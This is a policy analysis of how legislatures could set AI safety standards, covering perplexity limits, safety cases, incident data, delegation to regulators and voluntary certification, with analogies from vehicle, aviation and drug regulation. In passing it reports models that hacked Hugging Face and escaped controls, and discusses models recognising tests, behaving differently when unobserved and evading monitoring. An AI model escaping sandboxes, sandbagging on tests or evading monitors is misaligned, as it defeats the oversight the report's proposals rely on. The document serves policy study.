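The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 have roughly the same pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) but score 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores only 137. A limit would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, according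 to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange.

The second drawback is that a developer can raise a model's perplexity with almost no loss of capability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model could be very capable and still have infinite perplexity if it gave the letter Z a probability of zero. Other changes would be harder to notice. Suppose the developer of the model with a perplexity of 8 trains it to give 1% of correct tokens, all of them unimportant, a probability of one in a billion. Its perplexity rises to about 9.6, so it looks like a weaker model although it predicts the other 99% of the text as well as before.

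The third is that a limit on one stage of training would push developers to spend more on the other. Kaplan thinks reinforcement learning is more likely to make models behave in ways people didn't intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could then make models less safe even if every developer complied with it.

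Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity, using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because developers would put more effort into improvements the limit didn't restrict.

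The number can still be useful despite these problems. Pachocki himself listed several of them, including the difficulty of comparing laboratories and the advances outside pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that companies also split text into tokens differently, which changes the score, but still considers the measure highly useful. Larsen and colleagues favour the limit if a competent third party can inspect the training data and methods for tricks. Kaplan would add other measures, including a finished model's overall capability and its ability to evade monitoring. A developer could still game several measures at once, but it would take more work, and an auditor could investigate any contradictions between them.

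### Safety cases

Where no single measurement is enough, a developer can present a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain began to require a safety case for every offshore installation after an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988.

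A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model will not help anyone carry out a biological attack", and breaks it into smaller claims that evidence can support. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds of argument for AI:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- It might be able to, but outside controls would stop it.
- It could get past the controls, but it is trustworthy enough not to try.
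- Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

For Astra's hacking ability, the first argument no longer works. The second would need evidence that sandboxes contain the model and that monitors detect an escape. The third would have to account for the model recognizing when it is being tested, and the fourth works only if somebody has already made a safety case for the advisers.

The main advantage of a safety case is that it exposes the assumptions linking a test result to a conclusion. A developer that reports 10,000 clean tests would have to justify assuming that they resemble real use and that the model didn't recognise them as tests. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that governments could use safety cases to assess compliance with future rules. OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed that it had shelved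 GPT-6.1 Astra. It wants structured safety documentation to be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it calls full safety cases an aspiration, and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants will be hard.

Older industries have also written bad safety cases. A British military Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because the people preparing it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. In AI, Larsen and colleagues describe a promise to write a viable safety case as easier to game than perplexity. Because the developer chooses the argument and most of the evidence, the rigour of a safety case depends heavily on how demanding its reviewer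 is.

### Evidence from use

Unlike tests, real use involves billions of requests, genuine users and attackers, and fewer cues that the model is being tested. Drug regulators also rely on evidence from real use. They continue to collect reports after approval because a trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of a side effect can't rule out that it affects one patient in 1,000.

Incident data are useful for refuting assumptions. The models that hacked Hugging Face escaped "despite existing controls", according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Any safety case that relied on those controls would have needed immediate revision, regardless of earlier test results.

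Incident counts are poor evidence that a model is safe, because they depend on how many incidents the developer detects. Suppose a developer finds 40 serious incidents in a billion conversations. If its monitoring catches every incident, the rate is 1 in 25 million. If it catches only 1 in 100, there were 4,000 incidents, and the rate is 1 in 250,000. Other things being equal, a developer that monitors more carefully will report more incidents, so a law that punished high counts would discourage monitoring. Monitoring is also expensive. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new system has a computing overhead of about 20%.

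For the worst risks, this evidence may come too late. Near misses, such as an escape that harmed nobody or a dangerous answer that a filter blocked, are more useful because they can reveal a weakness before a catastrophe happens, but only if developers are required to report them.

### Outcomes a statute could demand now

A legislature could already require some outcomes, as long as it specified the test conditions along with the result.

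| Possible requirement | Could a statute demand it now? |
|---|---|
| The model improves results at a stated task, compared with people working without it | Yes, for specific claims. There is no equivalent for a general-purpose model as a whole. |
| The model fails at a stated task less than 0.1% of the time, with 95% confidence | Yes. About 3,000 clean, independent tests would be enough. |
| An agent stays within its authority and reports its actions accurately in a set of realistic tasks | Yes, although a model that recognises the tasks may behave better in them. |
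| Independent experts with stated access fail to defeat the safeguards in 300 hours | Yes, but the result goes out of date when somebody finds a new method of attack. |
| The model can't give meaningful help with a biological weapon | Only for models that are clearly too weak. Near the threshold, the answer depends on the test. |
| No attacker can defeat the safeguards | No. |
| The yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in a million | No. Nobody can measure it. |
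| The model behaves the same when nobody is testing it | No. Evaluators can find evidence against this, but can't yet establish it. |

The numbers in the table are only examples. Evaluators can tell a legislature how many tests would support a 0.1% limit, but not whether 0.1% is acceptable for a model that gives medical advice.

The tests a statute could enforce are useful mainly for catching bad models. If experts defeat a model's safeguards in ten minutes, the safeguards are clearly inadequate, but if they fail after 300 hours, a more patient team might still succeed. A sensible statute would therefore require a model to pass these tests before release, but would not treat a pass as proof of safety. For catastrophic risks that no test can settle, it could require a safety case that an outside expert can reject, and a new one if an incident contradicts an assumption in the old one. Passes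 should also expire, because a result from March is little evidence of how a model will behave after its developer retrains it in June, or of whether it will resist a jailbreak that appears online in July.

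## Should the legislature write the standard or let a regulator do it?

Whichever tests a law requires, somebody has to choose the pass mark and change it when a test stops working. The legislature can do this itself, or leave it to a regulator, a private standards body or approved verifiers. American law has tried all four, and the results favour giving a regulator the final say, but only if the legislature also gives it money, staff and clearly worded powers.

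### Four arrangements

- **The statute states the technical standard.** The federal Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 cut the lead allowed in children's products, in stages, to 100 parts per million.
- **The statute sets criteria and a regulator fills them in.** The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 works this way. Congress set three criteria for car safety standards, and an agency writes the standards.
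- **The law adopts a private body's standard.** Another section of the 2008 act made a toy safety standard compulsory. The standard came from ASTM International, a private organisation. When ASTM revises it, the new version becomes binding after 180 days unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission finds that it doesn't improve safety.
- **The government approves verifiers who bring their own metrics.** California's SB 813, as enacted, does this for AI.

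| | Statute | Regulator | Private standard | Approved verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Speed** | Sometimes quick after a scandal, slow to correct | Usually years per rule | Quick if a good standard already exists | Quick, since each verifier updates its own tests |
| **Expertise** | Borrowed from staff and witnesses | Depends on the budget | Deep, but mostly from industry | Uneven |
| **Accountability** | Voters can remove the authors | Courts and elected officials can overrule the agency | Weak, unless an agency can reject the standard | Weak, unless the government checks the verifiers' work |
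| **Openness to capture** | Lobbying while the bill is pending | Constant lobbying, and staff who hope for industry jobs | High if companies fill the committees | High if developers choose and pay the verifier |
| **Legal risk in the US** | Low | Moderate, because companies can challenge each rule | High if private decisions bind without government review | Low if voluntary, higher if a verdict can block a release |

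In many schemes, the legislature writes part of the standard and a regulator writes part. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, Congress would state the overall test, an Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements, and verifiers would propose the metrics.

### Numbers that go out of date

The Alliance for Secure AI argued in its letter supporting SB 813 that technical requirements in a statute "risk becoming obsolete before implementation". The group preferred a standing commission that would publish and update standards for independent verifiers to apply, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which quoted the letter.

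The lead limit supports this only in part. Congress acted quickly, passing the law about a year after a wave of toy recalls in 2007. But the limit also covered bicycles and off-road motorbikes, whose makers use small amounts of lead to make some metals easier to machine. The commission had little power to make exceptions, so Congress had to amend the law in 2011 to exempt off-road vehicles and loosen the limit for metal bicycle parts. The limit's scope was a mistake, but the number itself has lasted well because lead is as poisonous now as it was in 2008.

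AI has few constants like that. A threshold of 10^26 operations will miss dangerous models if developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing power. SB 53 contains that threshold, and a state agency can only recommend changing it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, considers this tolerable in a state whose legislature passes hundreds of substantive bills a year. It expects the same design to fail at the federal level, because Congress can take years to pass an update even when nearly everyone agrees on it. ARI therefore wants a federal agency to be able to change which models and developers the law covers and which incidents developers must report.

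The Alliance's argument is strongest for test conditions, such as how long experts must attack a model and with what tools. It is weaker for the harms a law aims to prevent, the penalties, and who has the power to stop a release. Those change slowly, and voters have a better claim to decide them than technical experts do.

### The Motor Vehicle Safety Act

The 1966 act is a useful model because Congress faced an industry that knew far more about its products than the government did. Its current text, in the U.S. Code's *§ 30111. Standards*, requires each standard to be practicable, to meet "the need for motor vehicle safety" and to be stated in objective terms. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards but doesn't approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles and face fines and recalls if the vehicles don't conform.

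Courts have enforced the three criteria. In *The Meaning of Practicability and the Vehicle Safety Act*, Jones (1988), then NHTSA's chief counsel, summarised the main rulings on "practicable". NHTSA may require technology that doesn't exist yet, so its standards can go beyond best practice, but the agency has to study the costs. In 1972 a court rejected a standard for retreaded tyres because NHTSA had not properly examined whether the industry could survive it. NHTSA must also consider whether the public will accept a safety device, because a seat belt doesn't protect people who refuse to wear it. The equivalent for AI might be a safeguard so irritating that users move to a less safe model.

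Jones also reports that when Chrysler complained it couldn't retool in time to use an optional headlamp design, the court doubted that practicability mattered much when the design was optional. By the same logic, a regulator could make a voluntary advanced standard much more demanding than a compulsory minimum, with less risk of losing in court.

The rule on truck brakes shows how a standard can be delayed and weakened when a regulator writes it. The Ninth Circuit's *Paccar Inc v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978) gives its history. Regulators announced in October 1967 that they would write a standard, and in 1970 they proposed that trucks be able to stop from 60 mph within 217 feet on a dry road. After repeated complaints from manufacturers, they raised the distance in steps to 293 feet. The standard took effect for trucks in March 1975.

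To stop that quickly, most trucks needed stronger front brakes and an antilock device, a small computer that releases the brake when a wheel starts to lock. The devices had worked well enough in early trials but often failed in mass production. One freight company found that 65% of the devices on its new trailers malfunctioned. When the device failed, the stronger brakes could make a truck swerve or jackknife. NHTSA had tested three of the new tractor-trailers.

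In April 1978, ten and a half years after the first announcement, the Ninth Circuit struck down the required stopping distances from 60 mph. The court agreed that trucks needed better brakes, but held that NHTSA had to check, with reasonable probability, that its rule would not make the roads more dangerous, and that the agency needed better evidence before enforcing the requirement. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake by limiting perplexity, if the limit pushed developers towards riskier kinds of training.

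### What counts as objective?

NHTSA had as much trouble with the word "objective" as with "practicable". In 1972 the Sixth Circuit held that the specification for the dummy manufacturers had to use in crash tests was not objective, and sent the rule back. The specification allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, so two laboratories could follow it exactly and get different results. NHTSA had taken it from SAE, an engineers' society, whose own committee considered it only a guide.

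Under the definition from that case, a test is objective if it gives the same result each time it is repeated under identical conditions and the result comes from instruments rather than from "the subjective opinions of human beings". A road surface with a specified level of grip meets the definition. The Ninth Circuit nevertheless found the truck-brake test impracticable, because the grip of a real road changes over time and manufacturers couldn't be sure of reproducing the official conditions.

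Many of the best AI tests would not meet this definition. Suppose a standard requires independent experts to spend 300 hours trying to get dangerous biological help from a model. The result may depend on the team's skill, even among competent teams, and each member has to judge which answers are dangerous. An automatically scored set of 3,000 questions would easily meet the definition if the standard specified how to deal with random variation in the answers, but a developer could train its model on the questions.

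Congress should therefore be careful about copying the word "objective". An AI law could instead require the regulator to publish the testers' qualifications, their tools, the time they have and the rules for scoring answers. Developers would then know what to expect, although two teams of testers might still disagree. The July draft of SB 813 required criteria to be "objective and clearly defined", perhaps without allowing for how strictly courts have read similar language in car law.

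### Years for each rule

In *Motor Vehicle Safety* (1989), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NHTSA took about two years on average to complete a rule. More recent rules have often taken longer. GAO's *Traffic Safety* (2022) examined 22 rules that Congress had ordered in 2012 and 2015. By April 2022 NHTSA had finished six, each between about five months and nearly six years late.

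GAO and the officials it interviewed gave three main reasons for the delays. First, some rules needed a lot of research. NHTSA had spent more than ten years on a side-impact test for child car seats, which required a new dummy and new crash procedures. Second, staff were short of time, and lawyers working on recall notices had tens of millions of faulty airbags to handle. The third reason was politics. NHTSA classified 42 of the 47 rules it began between autumn 2017 and autumn 2020 as deregulatory.

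According to NHTSA (2024), the agency completed 37 final rules in three years, partly because a 2021 law had increased its resources. By December 2024 it had finished 38 of the 57 rules Congress had required in 2012, 2015 and 2021. This total isn't directly comparable with GAO's, which left out minor changes. The pace may not last, because the agency's staff had fallen from a peak of 790 in 2024 to 554 in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026).

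Even two years may cover several generations of frontier AI models, so a regulator that had to repeat the full procedure for every new jailbreak would always be behind. The legislature could reduce this problem by letting the regulator use a shorter procedure to replace individual tests, while keeping the full one for setting the acceptable level of risk and the method for choosing tests. The statute would have to authorise the shorter procedure clearly.

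A legislature can also step in to settle a dispute that an agency has failed to settle, though it may still need the agency to work out the details. NHTSA's predecessor first proposed automatic protection for car passengers, such as airbags, in 1969. After years of litigation and delay, NHTSA cancelled the requirement in 1981, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that it had not justified the cancellation. In 1991, Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year. Early airbags then killed dozens of children and small adults in low-speed crashes, and in 1998 Congress ordered NHTSA to write new tests.

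### How much Congress can delegate

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, so a law that leaves decisions to an agency must contain an "intelligible principle" to guide those decisions. Under the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Congress has to make clear the general policy and the limits of the agency's power. This is a lenient test. The Court has only twice struck down statutes for giving the president or an agency too much discretion, both times in 1935.

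*Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001) is the closest precedent for AI. The Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits "requisite to protect the public health", with an adequate margin of safety. A lower court objected that this didn't specify how much pollution was too much. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the act, ruling that Congress didn't have to supply that number. On this reasoning, the FRONTIER Act's comparison of benefits and catastrophic risk would very probably be specific enough, and even "an appropriate level of risk" might be. But the Court added that Congress must give more guidance when it grants broader powers.

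A court can strike down an agency's rule for lack of evidence even when the statute behind it is valid. In 1978 the workplace safety agency, OSHA, cut the limit for benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. It knew that benzene caused leukaemia at much higher exposures, but hadn't shown how dangerous 10 parts per million was. The Supreme Court rejected the rule in the *Benzene* case in 1980. The leading opinion held that OSHA first had to find a significant risk that the new limit would reduce. As a rough guide, it suggested that a reasonable person might consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death significant, but not one in a billion. OSHA did the analysis and adopted the same limit in 1987.

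This burden of proof is a serious problem for catastrophic AI risk, because there are no deaths to count and competent estimates of the risk can differ by a factor of fifty. But the *Benzene* opinion allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them. Because the opinion interpreted OSHA's statute rather than the Constitution, Congress could write a different burden of proof for AI. For instance, it could let a regulator act when credible tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, without first estimating the probability of a disaster.

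The Supreme Court's decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) affects how Congress should word such a law. For 40 years, federal courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The decision ended that practice, so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. However, the old practice never governed standards that an agency sets under power Congress has expressly given it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *After Chevron* (2024). Courts still review such policy choices deferentially, asking whether the agency acted arbitrarily, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

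Suppose a developer trains a small model to imitate a much larger one, using far less than 10^26 operations. If the law itself defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them, a court will decide whether to count the larger model's training too, and the regulator's opinion won't bind the court. If the law instead lets the regulator define the term by rule, the court will mainly check that the definition is within the law's limits and that the regulator had good reasons for it.

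Congress would also need to grant the most drastic powers explicitly. Under the "major questions" doctrine, courts want clear authorisation before an agency decides a matter of great economic and political importance. A post on the law blog Notice & Comment suggests that this doctrine and the end of judicial deference to agencies explain why the Court has left the intelligible-principle test unchanged. An order to halt a leading model could easily count as a major question. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers are explicit enough to survive this objection, but its vague clause on "corrective action" might not be.

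### Seven commissioners

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the two-tier draft of SB 813 unless it was amended. Its first complaint, in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, was that no seven people could have the knowledge to judge standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Established standards bodies bring together thousands of specialists over many years.

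This is a good argument against seven people working alone, but NHTSA has only one administrator, who relies on hundreds of staff and on outside research contracts. SB 813 already required working groups, and the committee suggested that they draft individual standards for the commission to consider. The main difficulty was the cost of hiring enough experts. Fiscal analysts expected this to contribute to a total cost of tens of millions of dollars. The commission could also have started with frontier models and a few other urgent uses instead of covering the whole economy.

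The Chamber also warned that the commission might create "quasi-regulatory standards" without the usual public notice, comment and court review. California's Administrative Procedure Act is stricter than the Chamber implied. It defines a regulation to include any "standard of general application" that a state agency adopts to carry out the law it administers. The agency must normally allow at least 45 days for public comment, and the state's Office of Administrative Law then checks, among other things, that the regulation is necessary, clear and within the agency's powers. A later statute can override this procedure only if it does so expressly, and the drafts of SB 813 contained no such provision.

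The minimum compliance standards would therefore almost certainly have needed the full procedure. The advanced standards are a harder case because they were voluntary, but they would still have applied generally and implemented the commission's statute. The Chamber was right that the bill should have settled the question. Without an explicit clause, a developer that lost a contract because it failed an advanced assessment could have sued, arguing that the standard was void.

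California has its own limits on delegation. Under *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the lawmaking body must settle the fundamental policy itself and provide safeguards against abuse. In that case, the state's Supreme Court allowed the city of Alhambra to tie its firefighters' pay to pay in Los Angeles. The safeguard was that Los Angeles had no wish to overpay its own firefighters. A group of AI developers writing a standard for themselves has no comparable reason to be strict. The drafts of SB 813 gave the final decision to a public commission, which would have been a better safeguard, although the phrase "substantially exceeds" left the commission a lot of policy to settle.

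### Standards from private bodies

Private bodies often have the best engineers, and a legislature that adopts their work saves years. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that developers' expertise should inform federal rules, but argues that companies which might benefit from weak oversight must not write those rules. It calls for mandatory standards, with a government agency having the final say.

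American courts have come close to requiring the second part. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set working hours for the rest. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* calls the resulting limit the private nondelegation doctrine. In the 2025 case of the same name, the Court allowed a private company to help run a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. SCOTUSblog's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* explains that the Court did so because the Commission made all the decisions and the company gave only non-binding advice.

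A law requiring developers to follow whatever an industry forum recommends next year would therefore be risky. A law that let a regulator study the forum's recommendation and then adopt it would be much safer. The toy standard falls between the two because it updates automatically unless a public commission stops the update. A regulator can still lose in court over how it adopts a recommendation, as NHTSA did when it made a respected private body's rough guide for crash dummies compulsory without fixing the gaps.

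The same reasoning applies to verifiers. California's independent verification organizations (IVOs) raise little constitutional difficulty because nobody has to hire one. If a law made an IVO's approval a condition of release, and each IVO chose its own pass mark, a private company would decide who could enter the market. The law would be easier to defend if the government approved the pass mark and heard appeals.

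European courts allow more reliance on private standards, but increasingly treat them like law. *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016) concerned crushed stone that swelled beneath a Dublin youth centre and cracked the building. The dispute depended partly on a harmonised European standard for such stone. The EU's Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard because the standard was part of EU law, even though a private body had written it. The court reasoned that the European Commission had requested the standard, supervised the work and published a reference to it.

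In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), two non-profit organisations wanted free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. The standards bodies sell these standards and claim copyright in them. The court ordered the Commission to release the four standards because people must be able to read the rules that affect them. When harmonised standards for frontier AI eventually replace the EU's code of practice, developers and their critics should be able to read them without paying. But the standards bodies will have to fund their work in other ways, and companies with an interest in the result may offer them money.

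ARI's demand for government authority thus fits the American cases well and the European ones fairly well. Its objection to developers writing the rules is harder to satisfy. Few people outside the leading companies have worked on the largest models, so a regulator would have to hire from those companies or depend on their advice. It could at least publish that advice and explain when and why it disagreed.

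### Cars, aeroplanes and drugs

Anthropic has changed its mind about how soon binding standards should come. In 2024 it expected some form of outside testing to become compulsory, but thought that nobody yet knew the right standards and that building prototypes was the way to find them. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted binding rules. In the essay quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he compared frontier models to "cars, airplanes, or drugs" and proposed an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

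American law requires government approval before drugs and aircraft designs can be sold, but it lets carmakers certify their own cars. Amodei's proposal to block models that fail their tests is closer to the rules for drugs and aircraft. Those rules are the better analogy for catastrophic risk, because recalling a model after it has helped cause a pandemic wouldn't undo the harm.

Aviation regulators can also assess risk more precisely than an AI agency could. A failure that could destroy an airliner must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA usually takes to mean about one in a billion flight hours. Engineers can support such a figure by testing parts separately and calculating how often several would fail together. Nobody can yet break down an AI model this way, so an AI agency could have the FAA's power to refuse approval long before it could assess risk as precisely.

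The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, and its record shows the risk of doing so. Boeing's 737 MAX was certified this way, but two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Faulty sensor readings had triggered a flight-control system whose dangers Boeing had understated to the FAA. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020. Anthropic's policy framework avoids the most obvious form of this problem by requiring evaluators with no financial interest in the developer. It also proposes government or pooled funding, so that evaluators needn't depend on the companies they assess.

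OpenAI wants Congress to adopt mandatory national requirements based on capability. These have a clear advantage over a threshold based on computing power, since a small model that can design a pathogen is more dangerous than a large one that can't. But somebody has to decide when a model has reached a capability, and the answer depends on the test. OpenAI was rewriting its own thresholds as one of its models approached them. If Congress wrote the thresholds into a statute, it would soon have to rewrite them too, and if each developer interpreted them, the requirements would do little to constrain developers. OpenAI's proposal therefore works best with a regulator that chooses the tests and hears developers' objections, much as NHTSA does for cars.

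Without a written standard, the government may still restrict AI developers. According to ARI, the Trump administration effectively limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. ARI called this a de facto licensing scheme. A developer facing that kind of intervention has no published criteria to meet, and the public can't tell whether officials acted on evidence or favoured one company. Companies that oppose delegation to a regulator because it creates uncertainty probably have more reason to oppose this kind of intervention.

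### A federal centre without powers

Other lawmakers would start with voluntary federal standards. The U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), H.R. 9363, would give the Commerce Department's existing AI centre a statutory basis and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Representative Jay Obernolte, who also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, introduced the bill with four colleagues on June 18. The House Science Committee approved it 29 to 0 a week later.

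Under the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the centre would test models for national security risks if their developers agreed, help to write standards and best practices, and assess whether companies were adopting them. It could not make or enforce rules, and its authority would end after five years unless Congress renewed it.

There are good reasons to begin with a voluntary centre. Developers may share more with an office that can't punish them, and it could try several tests before anyone had to pass one. NHTSA might have avoided much of its trouble with truck brakes if it had done more trials before making the standard compulsory. A voluntary centre also needs no finding of significant risk, and companies have little reason to sue over advice they can ignore.

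But the bill authorises only $20 million a year for it and no more than 15 technical experts hired under a special pay rule. Obernolte called the money "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to provide $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported an increase. The bill had not reached the House floor by mid-September.

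Voluntary standards can later become law. Toy makers had used ASTM's standard voluntarily for about two decades before Congress made it compulsory, and by then the industry knew how to meet it. H.R. 9363 would make it harder to turn voluntary AI standards into law, because one clause would bar federal, state and local governments from using information a developer gave the centre to regulate that developer's related activities. The clause should encourage companies to cooperate with the centre. But a future regulator's rules would need strong evidence to survive the kind of court review that defeated the rules on benzene and truck brakes, and the clause might stop the regulator from using some of the best evidence.

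## Do voluntary higher standards change what companies do?

A developer can ignore a voluntary standard, so the standard will change its behavior only if the developer benefits from meeting it. Certification must also be accurate, or a developer can get that benefit without being any safer. Nobody has good evidence on either point for frontier AI yet, but carmakers, factories and other workplaces have decades of experience with standards above the legal minimum.

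### Six rewards

A law can attach several kinds of reward to a certificate, and some would matter much more than others to a frontier developer.

- **A defence or presumption in lawsuits.** The court starts by assuming that a certified developer isn't liable. This could be worth a great deal to a company with hundreds of millions of users, any of whom might sue.
- **Weight as evidence.** The developer can show the certificate to a judge or jury, who decide how much it proves. This is worth less, because the other side can answer it.
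- **Lighter inspection.** Regulators visit certified companies less often or ask them for fewer reports. California doesn't routinely inspect frontier developers, so it has little to lighten. The EU, which can demand information and access to models, has more to offer.
- **Public purchasing.** Governments buy only certified models, or prefer them. Cloud companies put up with a long federal security review, FedRAMP, because they want federal customers. One state has less influence. A $20 million contract is 0.04% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in annual sales.
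- **Cheaper insurance.** An insurer charges less if certified developers make fewer claims. That could work for common losses such as leaked data, but insurers have no claims history for AI catastrophes and couldn't pay for a pandemic. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* examines how insurance could support outside assessment, for which it finds too little demand at present.
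- **A public rating.** Customers compare developers' results, and the better ones win business.

Suppose a certificate is worth $25 million a year. One developer already has every safeguard the standard requires, so it pays $1 million for the assessment and joins. A rival would also have to spend $30 million on safeguards, so it stays out. The certified developer is safer than the uncertified one, but neither has changed its safeguards. Researchers call this selection. The scheme has an effect only if a company improves because of it, as the rival probably would if the certificate were worth $40 million.

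### Ohio's bill and Connecticut's pilot

Two states have taken up the idea of licensed verifiers, but with different rewards for developers. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* would give developers strong protection in lawsuits. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), known as SB 5, only lets a court consider the verifier's certificate.

| | Ohio HB 628 | Connecticut SB 5 |
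|---|---|---|
| **Status** | Not passed | Enacted; the pilot runs from July 2027 to June 2030 |
| **Who approves verifiers** | The Attorney General, who can pass the job to an advisory council | The Department of Consumer Protection, which can approve up to five |
| **Effect when an injured person sues** | Presumption against liability | Certificate is admissible evidence |
| **Effect when the state enforces the law** | Not specified | None; the certificate is inadmissible |
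| **Who chooses and pays the verifier** | Not specified | Not specified |

Both define a verifier as a body that checks AI models against standards "reflecting best practices". They also require the verifier to propose an acceptable level of risk or mitigation, with metrics and targets. They therefore combine best practice with outcomes, as SB 813's deleted tier did, but under these, each verifier proposes its own figures and the state approves them.

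Ohio's presumption would apply if a licensed verifier had verified the model for the risk that caused the injury. To overcome it, the injured person would have to prove that the defendant did at least one of six listed things and that this conduct was a proximate cause of the injury. The list includes acting recklessly, misleading the verifier, hiding a newly identified risk and ignoring a correction the verifier ordered. The proof would have to be clear and convincing, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not".

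Ordinary carelessness isn't on the list. Suppose a verified model recommends a dangerous dose of medicine for a child because neither the developer nor the verifier tested it on children's doses. The parents could still lose even if they proved that any careful developer would have run the test. The presumption isn't limited to developers, so a clinic that relied on the model might also use it.

The bill is much harsher on verifiers. The Attorney General "shall revoke" a verifier's licence if a verified model causes a material harm of the kind the verifier was trying to prevent, although the Attorney General may first let the verifier fix the problem. Read literally, this means a verifier could lose its licence over one injury among 100 million users. Connecticut's version is more sensible, since a harm is grounds for removing a verifier only if it reveals a material deficiency in the verifier's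 methods. The state may also remove a verifier on other grounds, such as misleading verification.

A verifier in Ohio could also change its tests as soon as it notified the Attorney General, who would then have six months to object. This would let verifiers respond quickly to a new jailbreak, but it would also let them weaken a test and certify models under it for months.

In Connecticut, a developer cannot rely on the evidence rule if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a required correction. The judge may therefore have to decide whether the developer was reckless, often the main dispute in the case, before the jury can see the certificate. Participation must also be transparent to the public, which should make it harder to try several verifiers quietly and announce only the best result.

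Connecticut's law was enacted on May 27, 2026, and took effect in stages, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* (2026). The state must evaluate the law's voluntary pilot by the end of 2028, and may consider how many companies took part and whether the verifiers met their targets. The evaluation could provide the first real evidence on a voluntary AI tier, but it will cover only 18 months, and the department must run the pilot within its existing budget.

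Ohio's bill has made little progress. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* lists three committee hearings in March 2026 and no vote. Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that the state was unlikely to pass AI rules before its December deadline. The Ohio Chamber of Commerce supported the bill, while California's chamber opposed the two-tier SB 813, which lacked the presumption in Ohio's bill. That liability protection probably explains part of the difference between the chambers' positions. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *H.B. 628, Fiscal Note* also identifies the protection as a possible incentive for developers to seek verification.

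### Crash ratings

The best evidence that a standard above the legal minimum can change an industry comes from cars. In the late 1970s, NHTSA began crashing new cars into a barrier at 35 mph and publishing the results. The legal standard used 30 mph, and the faster crash involves about 36% more energy because energy rises with the square of speed. Carmakers don't have to do well in the faster test, but since the 1990s buyers have been able to compare the results as star ratings.

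Cars with better ratings protect their drivers better in real head-on collisions. In 1994 Charles Kahane, a NHTSA statistician, studied head-on collisions between two cars whose drivers both wore seat belts. After he adjusted for the cars' weight and the drivers' age and sex, the driver of a car with a good test result was about 20–25% less likely to die than the driver of a car with a poor one. Comparing two drivers in the same collision largely rules out the explanation that buyers of safer cars crash less often.

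The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, runs its own crash tests. When it began side-impact tests in 2003, only about one in five vehicles earned the top rating. IIHS later found that drivers of vehicles with the top side rating were 70% less likely to die in a driver's-side crash than drivers of vehicles with the lowest. By 2021 nearly every new model had the top rating, so IIHS introduced a harder test, and only one of the first 20 small SUVs tested earned the top rating.

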